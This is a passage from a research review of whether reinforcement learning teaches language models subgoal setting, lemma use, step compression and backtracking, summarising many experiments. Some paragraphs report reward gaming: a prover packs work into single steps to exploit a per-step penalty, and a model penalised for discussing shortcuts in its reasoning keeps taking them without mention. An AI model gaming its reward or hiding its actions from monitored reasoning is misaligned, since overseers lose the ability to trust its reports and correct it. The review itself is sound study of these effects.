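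Park and colleagues conclude that the usual order is inherent to reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the puzzles alone don't determine that order. But the supervised model also had no reasoning trace, and it learned so few four-number patterns reliably that the researchers had to lower their threshold from 80% correct to 50% to see any order. They also ran each version only once.

The result may be partly due to how the two methods learn. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a correct example of every pattern, however hard the pattern is to find. Reinforcement learning can reward a solution only after the model has found it, so it reinforces easily found patterns earlier.

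### Splits in formal proofs

Park and colleagues looked for the same preference in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, some of which split a goal into two. For example, the goal of proving that one statement holds if and only if another does can be split into proving each direction. The researchers counted the tactics in each half and called a proof left-heavy if at least 60% were in the first half and right-heavy if at most 40% were.

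Goedel-Prover-V2-32B was trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Of the proofs it learned to imitate, 51% were balanced, 14% left-heavy and 35% right-heavy. When the trained model proved a sample of the same theorems, 56% of its proofs were balanced, 16% left-heavy and 29% right-heavy. Existing proofs of theorems from another source were split almost evenly among the three shapes, but 68% of the model's proofs of those theorems were balanced and only 13% were right-heavy.

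This is weak support for the lookahead explanation. The model from before reinforcement learning wasn't available, so the shift could have happened while the model was learning to imitate. Lookahead may also matter less in Lean. The theorem usually makes clear that a proof needs two directions and fixes which comes first, so the model doesn't have to guess whether a split will help, whereas it does have to guess when it writes "8 /".

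### Whether provers learn to introduce lemmas

Lean's "have" tactic is also a close equivalent of a stated subgoal. It introduces an intermediate claim, or lemma, which the prover must prove and can then use. These statements are easier to count than subgoals in prose, and Lean checks that the claims are true. If rewards for complete proofs taught models to set subgoals, one might expect "have" statements to become more common during training.

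In *Kimina-Prover Preview*, a presentation about a prover trained by reinforcement learning, Li (2025) lists decomposed proofs with "have" statements as part of an emergent human-like style. But the model had first learned its reasoning format from about 20,000 examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the presentation gives no counts from before and after reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), by contrast, decomposition was deliberately built into training. A larger model wrote proof outlines as series of "have" statements, and a smaller prover completed them.

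*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. It reports on Reaper-1, a 1.7-billion-parameter prover that proposes one step at a time while a search program explores the alternatives. Reaper-1 first learned from existing proofs, then went through five stages of reinforcement learning, in which it imitated steps from successful proofs the search had found. Over the 25 batches of the last stage, the share of steps that introduced a lemma or a similar structure rose from 9.3% to 31.4%, almost entirely because "have" steps became more common. Each batch used different theorems, but the share also rose on a fixed set of 151 test problems, from 15.9% before the last stage to 35.3% after it.

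On that fixed set, however, the average proof shrank from 11.2 steps to 5.2. Multiplying the share by the number of steps gives about 1.8 lemma-introducing steps per proof both before and after, so lemmas became a larger part of each proof mainly because other steps disappeared. Counting every "have", including those nested inside other steps, gives a small rise, from about 1.8 to 2.2 per proof. In the 25 batches, the median proof shortened only from seven steps to five, so the number of lemmas per proof probably did increase there.

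Many of the missing steps had moved inside the remaining ones. Training gave Reaper-1 a penalty of one unit for every step, however much it contained, and later batches favoured the successful proofs with the lowest estimated penalty. A "have" statement with its own proof inside counts as a single step, so packing work into it lowers the penalty. The median step grew from 23 characters to 66. Wang and colleagues think the model became better at finding useful intermediate results, but acknowledge that it also exploited this way of counting.

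A "have" statement, like a stock phrase, can add nothing to a proof. Wang and colleagues show two proofs that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n natural numbers. The earlier model's proof runs to dozens of lines and includes two "have" statements, both of which only restate something already known. The later model's proof is better organised and much shorter, and it has no "have" statements. Counting only the lemmas that later steps use would be more meaningful than counting all of them.

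Other provers' training also rewards more than a complete proof. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, loses one point for each tactic. When a proof splits into separate goals, only the longest branch counts. A split into two branches of five tactics each therefore loses five points, while a split into branches of one and eight loses eight, even though it uses fewer tactics in total. Hubert and colleagues point out that this encourages the model to find subgoals of similar difficulty.

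*Prover Agent* (2025) includes a theorem that, under simplifying assumptions, the best lemmas divide a problem into parts of roughly equal difficulty. If a prover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a proof in one attempt, it needs about 10,000 attempts on average. Two independent lemmas with a 1 in 100 chance each need about 200 in total, if the prover can keep the first while it works on the second. With chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1,010. But AlphaProof's reward directly favours balanced splits, so finding more of them after training would not show that rewarding correct proofs is enough to produce them.

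## Models trained from scratch on known data

A program can read the structure of Countdown solutions and Lean proofs, but most of the models in those studies had first been trained on huge collections of text that outsiders can't search. If such a model starts to break problems into parts, outsiders can't tell how many examples of this it had already seen. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on data they chose or generated themselves. They can then check whether a behaviour occurs anywhere in the training data and in the model's samples.

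Knowing the training data doesn't settle everything, because a model can write something the data never contained, if only by mistake. The models are also small, with at most a billion parameters, and many of the tasks are artificial. The experiments therefore show what reinforcement learning can do under known conditions better than they explain what happened in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### One format out of three

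In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three sets of solved problems. Each set had a recognisable format. TinyGSM contained short programs, OpenMathInstruct1 code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning, mainly PPO, on school-level word problems from GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

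A small model pretrained on all three sets was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style programs before the end of its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose most in that period. By the end of training, pass@64 had fallen slightly. With a penalty ten times stronger for moving away from the base model, the model still wrote some solutions in prose and pass@64 held steady, while pass@1 ended up about the same.

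This is a clear case of elicitation, since all three formats were in the pretraining data and in the base model's responses. Models did not always converge on the format that was most common at the start. One small model began with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but converged on TinyGSM, which was more accurate. We would expect this if training favours whatever is more common among correct responses than among wrong ones.

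A format's initial accuracy is only a rough guide to whether it will spread. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mixture of formats but converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and became less accurate. The billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets came to prefer prose, which at the start had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. Its prose solutions may have had more room to improve.

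Reinforcement learning also did more than select a format. The same billion-parameter model improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, although its reinforcement learning used only the easier GSM8K problems. Another model, whose pretraining data included solved problems only from TinyGSM, improved from 4.8% to 9.6%.

The result from Zhao and colleagues suggests one way a model could state more subgoals without gaining any new ability, though they did not count subgoals. A sentence such as "first we need to find the price of one ticket" is more likely in a prose solution than in a short program. A model that switched from programs to prose would probably state more subgoals, even if it had only learned which of its existing formats to use.

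### A rewriting language with twenty letters

Selecting a format doesn't require a model to do anything new. Abdulsalam and colleagues designed a task on which the base model's usual method would often fail, then examined what replaced that method.

The artificial language has 20 letters. Each letter has one to three possible expansions, which are strings of two to six letters, and no two letters share an expansion. Replacing an expansion with its letter, called a contraction, is therefore unambiguous. If c expands into ae, then ae can contract only to c.

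The pretraining data consisted of chains of 5 to 50 random moves. Each line gave the current word, one expansion or contraction, and the resulting word. No line combined two moves, and the chains had no goal.

Reinforcement learning added the goal of contracting a word back to the letter it came from. A program made each word by choosing a letter and expanding it repeatedly. The reward was 1 if the final letter was correct and each line started with the word that ended the previous line, and 0 otherwise. The program did not check whether the moves were legal.

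Each response could be at most 256 tokens long. In the easiest of five groups of problems, a solution made of single contractions fits within this limit. In the second group, even the shortest such solution is one contraction too long, and the excess grows by one contraction with each later group. The training problems came only from the first three groups.

| Group | Single contractions beyond the limit | Base model's pass@1024 |
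|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% |
| **All** | | **17.5%** |

Groups 4 and 5 each had 16 test problems, and none of the 32,768 responses to them succeeded. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems from both groups within 16 attempts.

The length limit applied to the base model too, so the zeros show that it practically never found a short enough solution. With more space, it might still have worked its way back to the right letter. Its failure to find short solutions is still a real gap in its abilities, because its pretraining data contained no examples of how to shorten one.

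### How single steps became procedures

Suppose that ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a. Starting from bae, the base model needs two lines:

1. bae becomes bc, because ae contracts to c.
2. bc becomes a.

The trained model could write a single line in which bae becomes a. This is legal because it has the same effect as the two contractions in sequence. Abdulsalam and colleagues call it a macro contraction. It can save many tokens because it removes a whole line, and every line contains the full word before and after the move. The model also learned parallel contractions, which carry out two unrelated moves at once. For example, if dff contracts to b, dffae can become bc in one line.

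Because they knew all the rules, the researchers could classify every line the model wrote. Early in training, successful responses consisted mostly of single contractions, which became more reliable. Macro contractions began to increase at around iteration 5,000 and overtook single ones by about 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The discovery of new macros peaked at around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macros in the model's responses had appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was mostly reusing procedures it had already built up.

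The first macros must have arisen without any reward for macros, because GRPO can't directly reinforce something that occurs in no rollout. They may have begun as slips, since a model that accidentally leaves out the line containing bc has written a valid macro. Most slips would be illegal, though, and the reward would have been the same for an illegal jump to the right letter as for a valid macro. The result therefore depends on the line-by-line check, which showed that illegal shortcuts stayed rare under GRPO.

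Joining steps into a procedure is related to stating subgoals but differs from it. In the example, the macro removes the intermediate result bc from the trace, so a count of stated intermediate results would be lower after training. Both involve knowing which steps belong together, and a model would need that knowledge to choose bc as a subgoal. The tight limit rewarded leaving bc out. With a higher limit, training might well have favoured writing it down, much as higher limits led to longer step-by-step solutions in Xue and colleagues' experiments with polynomial equations.

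### Why rejection fine-tuning stopped improving

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning, using the same problems and the same number of rollouts per problem. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than GRPO did at first, but its gains then levelled off while GRPO's continued. The gap was largest on the hardest problems.

The early success of rejection fine-tuning has a mathematical explanation. If J is the probability of success and π is the model's probability of writing a given response, then for rewards of 0 and 1 the gradient of J is

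∇J = P(success) × E[∇ log π(response) | success]

Rejection fine-tuning updates the model using the average on the right, without the factor P(success). So with unlimited samples and very small updates, it changes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning.

In practice, each round uses a limited number of samples, and a correct response may contain an unhelpful illegal rewrite. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy that rewrite, whereas with GRPO the model can learn from failed attempts to avoid it. The counts fit this explanation. The model trained by rejection fine-tuning explored enough to try many shortcuts, but it selected poorly among them, and most of those it tried were illegal.

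### What pretraining had to contain

The researchers could also change the pretraining data to see whether the procedures still emerged. The program that generated the chains weighted contractions relative to expansions. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a 25% chance, and a weight of 4 gives it a 57% chance. A higher weight produces more contractions and longer runs of them.

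Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed macro or parallel contractions during reinforcement learning. With higher weights, both appeared earlier and more often. To test whether the number of contractions or their arrangement was responsible, the researchers created a data set with about as many contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but with fewer of them in succession. The model pretrained on it behaved much like the one pretrained with a weight of 1. Evidently the model needed examples of one contraction leading to another, not just single contractions.

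The macro was new to the model as a single move, though the pretraining data could have contained its two steps on successive lines, with bae becoming bc and then bc becoming a. If ordinary language models learn similarly, worked solutions in which each result feeds into the next should prepare them better for reinforcement learning than the same number of isolated calculations.

### The same experiment with a larger model

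Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger, on simplifying Boolean circuits, which are sequences of gates that combine true and false values. An XOR gate outputs "true" only if its two inputs differ, so B XOR B is always false, and A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. A step-by-step solution simplifies one gate per line, while a macro simplifies both gates at once.

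Qwen had almost certainly seen Boolean algebra in pretraining, so the researchers replaced the names of the gates with arbitrary tokens. They taught the model what the tokens meant by fine-tuning it on single-gate simplifications that included none of the macros below. They then trained it using GRPO, with a reward for the final answer and a 128-token limit.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits in the easiest group but rarely solved any in the four harder groups, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits in each of those groups, respectively, within 16 attempts. A solution counted only if every step was valid. Each success in the harder groups used at least one macro.

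| Macro | Required by the training problems | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variables had different names in every problem, so the model can't have memorised particular strings. The first three macros all remove a part of the circuit that always has the same value. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it. Training therefore extended the operation to a closely related simplification but not to one of a different kind.

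By using Qwen, the researchers lost the main advantage of known data, because the model had probably seen all four of these identities in their usual notation. However, the fourth did not appear, even though it is a standard textbook law and might have been expected to appear if reinforcement learning had simply revived existing knowledge. Its absence is weak but useful evidence that the model built the other macros during training.

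### Longer word problems

A tight length limit favours shorter traces, but decomposition usually makes traces longer. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied problems that need longer solutions. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, for example about the number of schools in a city. A program generated each problem from a graph of interdependent quantities, and they measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. In tests, a response counted as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

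The pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. The researchers trained copies of the model with GRPO on 200,000 problems from different ranges of difficulty. On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range the training problems came from. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised both pass@1 and pass@128 on test problems in that range and on those with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%.

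Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. If the problems are too easy, training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. If they are too hard, few groups of rollouts contain a success to learn from. The researchers recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, and choosing new ones as the model improves.

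A second experiment measured how much exposure to a kind of story the model needed in pretraining. The pretraining data included problems with up to 20 operations set in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems set in another. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, with up to 20 operations. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve longer problems of that kind. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve them, even with 20 operations. The minimum therefore lies between 0.1% and 1%. One percent of the 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, which is a great many two-operation problems.

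The third experiment divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training, which here meant imitating worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Spending most of the computation on mid-training and a little on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while more reinforcement learning helped on the hardest problems.

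Finally, the researchers rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers. Pass@1 on the 15–20 range rose by 4–5%. Some gain was to be expected because the test also required correct steps, but the increase shows that rewarding only the answer had left some faulty reasoning in place.

The pretraining solutions already broke problems into parts, introducing each quantity before calculating it, as in "Define elephants in Cedar Valley as f; so f = 2". These results therefore do not show that reinforcement learning created the habit. The base model had learned to write ten such steps, and reinforcement learning helped it write 20. Much of this gain may be what Park and colleagues call length generalisation, though the longer problems also contained new arrangements of dependent quantities.

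### Functions inside functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled the skills being studied but not the pretraining data. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and invented 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes consecutive repeated characters, so "aab" becomes "ab". They first fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions for each function. The model could see the definitions while producing those solutions but not during fine-tuning, so it had to memorise what each function does.

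The second stage used GRPO with a reward for the correct final string. Some models trained on single functions (level 1) and others on one function inside another (level 2). The researchers then tested them on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this stage.

| Second-stage training | Level 2 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on level 1 | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on level 2 | 15% | at most 2.6% |
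| GRPO on level 2 | 64% | 27% |

A model trained with GRPO on a mixture of levels 1 and 2 reached similar accuracy at level 3 and about 15% at level 4. In pass@k tests at levels 1 and 2, the model from before GRPO caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew. At level 5, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that studies of ordinary benchmarks miss such gains because base models can already solve the problems in those benchmarks given enough attempts.

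They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the responses to level 3 problems. Before GRPO, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, for example by applying only one function. After GRPO on level 2, none did, and the most common mistake was applying one of the functions incorrectly. The model had learned to work through the nested functions in order, which is a form of decomposition. But the problem specifies that order, so the model never has to choose an intermediate result to aim for.

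Countdown requires more choice than the string task. The researchers taught some models both the string functions and the basic skills for Countdown, then applied reinforcement learning only to strings. On puzzles with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% without reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single functions and 35% after training that included nested ones. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely, even after the same string training. Practice at combining steps therefore seems to transfer between tasks, although it raised accuracy on four-number puzzles to only about 6%.

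Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already have learned to compose functions in general, so training may only have amplified that ability. The objection is fair. The string functions were new to Llama, but it had surely seen nested functions in ordinary code, which are also worked out from the inside out.

### When knowing the parts is not enough

Other researchers have had less success getting models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to training that never rewards combining the skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills,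 while training on separate skills helps much less with combined tasks.

Rewarding a model for solving combined problems doesn't always teach it to combine skills. *Select and Improve* applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Models improved substantially if they had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning, but not at all if they had learned only the individual problems. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on four nested string functions left accuracy below 3%. Supervised practice with combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

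Qu tries to predict such outcomes from whether a model lacks the parts or only fails to combine them. A small experiment tests the idea with five-digit strings and two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and then applying G gives 12134. Each test problem needs two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

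Three small models went through different fine-tuning and then the same GRPO training. The table shows pass@1 before and after GRPO.

| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
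| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the third row, all three models performed F and G perfectly when asked for one at a time, but solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma did learn, because its 128,000 responses to the training problems before reinforcement learning included a few correct ones, which were enough for training to build on. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts.

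The models in the second row had seen G only inside combinations. They almost never performed it correctly by itself, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions, so failing an isolated test doesn't show that a model lacks the part. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't establish whether testing the parts improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions.

Qu also suggests measuring how often a model finishes a correct solution when given the first few steps. Giving a base model only the first subgoal would be a special case.

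### Where amplifying ends and composing begins

The results of these studies conflict less than the titles suggest, because each result depends on how far the test problems were from what the model could already do.

| Study | Within reach before reinforcement learning | Reached only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | All three solution formats | Nothing clear, since pass@64 fell slightly |
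| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 10 operations, and some problems with 11–14 | Many problems with 15–20 operations |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions and some pairs | Many deeper combinations |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Single contractions and a few short solutions | Compressed solutions to the hardest problems |

The middle column describes elicitation and the last column is better described as composition, though the boundary depends on the number of samples. For example, Gemma's combinations in Qu's experiment would count as absent after 64 attempts at each test problem, but as present after a search through the training problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in chess models pretrained on human games. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred,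 while on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent.

In the experiments where composition succeeded, the model could already solve some of the training problems occasionally. From the rewards on those problems, it learned something that also worked on harder ones. This explains why Yuan and colleagues succeeded by training on pairs of functions, while the model in *Select and Improve* that had never seen a chain made no progress on chains of three to five parts. It also fits the failures where the model lacked a part altogether, as with fine-tuning on F only. None of these studies found a behaviour that reinforcement learning created without any precursor.

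The limit on response length determined what kind of procedure the models built. Abdulsalam and colleagues set a limit that made step-by-step solutions to the harder problems impossible, so training favoured combining steps. Training favoured longer solutions in Zhang and colleagues' study because harder problems required more steps. The reward also mattered. Yuan and colleagues checked only the final string, whereas Qu's program required every intermediate result to be correct, which rules out answers that are right by luck but can make the first success harder to find.

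No experiment has yet settled whether reinforcement learning can produce subgoal setting in a model that never saw it in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' models had seen intermediate quantities introduced by name throughout pretraining, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned to leave intermediate results out. Researchers could pretrain a model on the same word problems, with solutions that calculate each quantity but never announce it first, and then reward only correct answers. If announcements appeared and became more common, they could search all the pretraining data to confirm that the model hadn't copied them.

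## Tests of whether the stated steps affect the answer

Because GRPO reinforces text based only on its correlation with correct answers, a sentence can become common in traces without helping the model solve problems. If a model writes "let me double-check" whenever it reaches the target in Countdown, the phrase will become more common as accuracy rises, even if deleting it would change no answers.

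A model can also continue a behaviour after it stops mentioning it in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To find out whether a step matters, researchers have to change or suppress it and see what happens to the answers. They have done this much more for backtracking than for subgoal setting.

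### Changes of course in a million traces

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked whether responses are more accurate when the model changes its approach partway through. They used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle solved by sliding vehicles around a grid to free one car. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. Every 50 training steps, each model answered the same test problems eight times at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), which produced just over a million traces in total.

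A trace counted as containing a shift if it had a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o judged that the model had changed its strategy. This excluded changes of strategy without such a cue.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
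| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Shifts were rare and did not become more frequent or more helpful during training. The smallest model's reported overall accuracy was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without one. That comparison is misleading because about 83% of the traces with shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

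The mathematics results are more informative, but part of the gap there arises because hard problems produce both more shifts and more mistakes. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem and adjusted for temperature, the gap for the smallest model shrank from about 18 percentage points to 8. The crossword advantage shrank to about 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

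Even the remaining 8 points don't show that changing course does harm, because a model has more reason to change course once something has gone wrong. Suppose a model usually succeeds when its first approach goes smoothly. When it gets stuck, it succeeds 5% of the time if it persists and 20% of the time if it tries something else. Changing course quadruples its chance of success, yet the traces with shifts will still be less accurate than the rest. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call shifts symptoms of unstable reasoning, which fits the data. They also describe shifts as generally harmful, which this kind of comparison can't establish.

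They also defined an "aha moment" more strictly. The model had to have almost always failed a problem, and rarely shifted on it, until some point in training. At that point, its responses with a shift had to be more accurate than its responses to the problem overall. Such cases were extremely rare. But this definition covers only useful shifts that appear suddenly during training. It excludes any that the model could already make at the start, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, was already reflecting before reinforcement learning.

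The training runs were also modest. The smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, so the results may not apply to a model trained for as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers did test DeepSeek-R1, but they report its shift rate as at most 0.25% in one place and almost 5% in another.

They then prompted the smallest model to reconsider by querying it again after it had answered and adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and made about 23,500 right ones wrong. The gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain, as measured by token entropy. Spontaneous shifts did not reliably help, even in the most uncertain fifth of responses.

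The added words contain two instructions, to reconsider and to reason step by step, and the step-by-step instruction may help by itself. Repeating the second pass with only that instruction would show how much of the gain comes from reconsidering. Timing may matter too, since inserting "Wait" by fixed rules made Qwen3-4B-Base less accurate.

### Removing the signal to backtrack

*Backtracking is Decorative* (ICML 2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers found an internal signal that leads models trained by reinforcement learning to backtrack, interrupting themselves with words such as "Wait" or "Actually". When they removed the signal, backtracking fell by about half but accuracy did not change. This held for several model families, in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. They conclude that backtracking is not how reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

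In one model, researchers traced the decision to backtrack through four parts: a sensor, an evaluator of whether the reasoning so far is correct, a gate that combines the two, and an actuator that produces the interrupting word. The base model already had every part except the gate. The decision came before the word, which agrees with *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), in which internal features active just before "wait" predicted the word and influenced the reasoning that followed.

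If this account is right, backtracking in that model is closer to composed than to elicited, because training connected parts the model had already learned in pretraining. Ward and colleagues found something similar in a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The account can't be true of every model, though, since some base models already backtrack.

The experiment is also weaker evidence against backtracking than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a model backtracks eight times in a response and catches a mistake only once. Removing four of the other seven instances would halve the rate of backtracking without reducing accuracy. Average accuracy can also stay the same if improvements on some problems offset losses on others. Removing almost all backtracking and reporting results separately for problems where the model's first approach fails would be a stronger test.

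### Backtracking before and after the answer

Reasoning models often continue reasoning long after they have reached an answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, marked every sentence in which a model proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. They studied Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, all with 32 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average.

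The researchers then tried to make the models stop sooner. At each proposal, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted its average internal activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a direction for confidence. Adding this direction after an intermediate proposal shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and removed between two and six further proposals, with little loss of accuracy.

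Increasing confidence from the start seems riskier than waiting. Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with an immediate increase, but only to 79.2% when the increase began after 5,000 tokens. Early backtracking may therefore be more useful than late backtracking. The evidence is weak, however, because the five-point drop is only six responses out of 120. Waiting also didn't help the distilled model, whose accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.8% without the delay and to 58.3% with it.

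Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, looked at timing in 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its thinking mode turned off, scored each line for how strongly it backtracked. At a fairly low threshold, at least 93% of correct traces contained backtracking, so its presence was not a sign of failure. The difference lay in when it happened:

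| AIME 2024, at the same threshold | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 4–5% | 21–25% |
| Clusters of backtracks per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |

A cluster here means two or more backtracks, each starting within 500 words of the one before. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi interpret early, isolated backtracks as healthy repair and late clusters as a sign that the model is no longer making progress. This is plausible, but late clusters may simply reflect the difficulty of the problem. With 100 attempts at each problem, a natural next step would be to compare correct and wrong attempts at the same problem.

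The word "wait" can likewise mean different things at different points, so a total count mixes different uses. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses before the correct answer suddenly becomes likely, when the model is still rethinking, from later uses, when it is mostly rechecking.

Backtracking may also reflect real uncertainty even when the text does little to resolve it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished traces. On MMLU, a benchmark of mostly recall questions, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, well before it was apparent in the text. On harder science questions, the predictions improved gradually as the reasoning continued.

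Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed substantially. This counts against the idea that models backtrack purely out of habit. But results were inconsistent on whether the backtracking and the change in prediction coincided, so the text may not have caused the change.

Perhaps the clearest case for backtracking comes from *BODHI* (2026), which placed models in about 2,500 dead ends where they could reach the goal only by reversing their last move. A distilled version of Qwen3-8B gave the reversing move no probability in 2,422 of them. A version trained by reinforcement learning did better, but still gave it no probability in 1,824. Models trained by reinforcement learning also recovered more often than the distilled models when the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into a mathematical solution. Because both comparisons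 are with distilled models, they don't show how much either kind of training adds to a base model.

Removing only the useless backtracking is difficult. *VERS* (2026) built a steering direction from redundant doubt alone, and it saved about as many tokens and lost about as much accuracy as a direction built from all doubt. The paper also tried switching the steering off wherever a probe predicted that a useful check might begin. This gave 86.75% accuracy and saved fewer tokens than switching it off at random places, which gave 87.75%. The models may represent useful and redundant doubt similarly, in which case suppressing one will tend to suppress the other.

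Backtracking and accuracy both increase during training, but this is poor evidence that backtracking causes the improvement, because much of it comes after the answer and models can often do without it. None of these experiments removed only the backtracking that abandons a failing approach, so they don't show whether that kind improves accuracy. The value of backtracking also depends on the problem. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared it with making several separate attempts at Countdown and Sudoku, and found that neither was always better.

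### How much one sentence changes the answer

The best evidence that planning matters comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. They measured the influence of individual sentences by having a model continue its trace many times with and without each one:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and sample 100 continuations.
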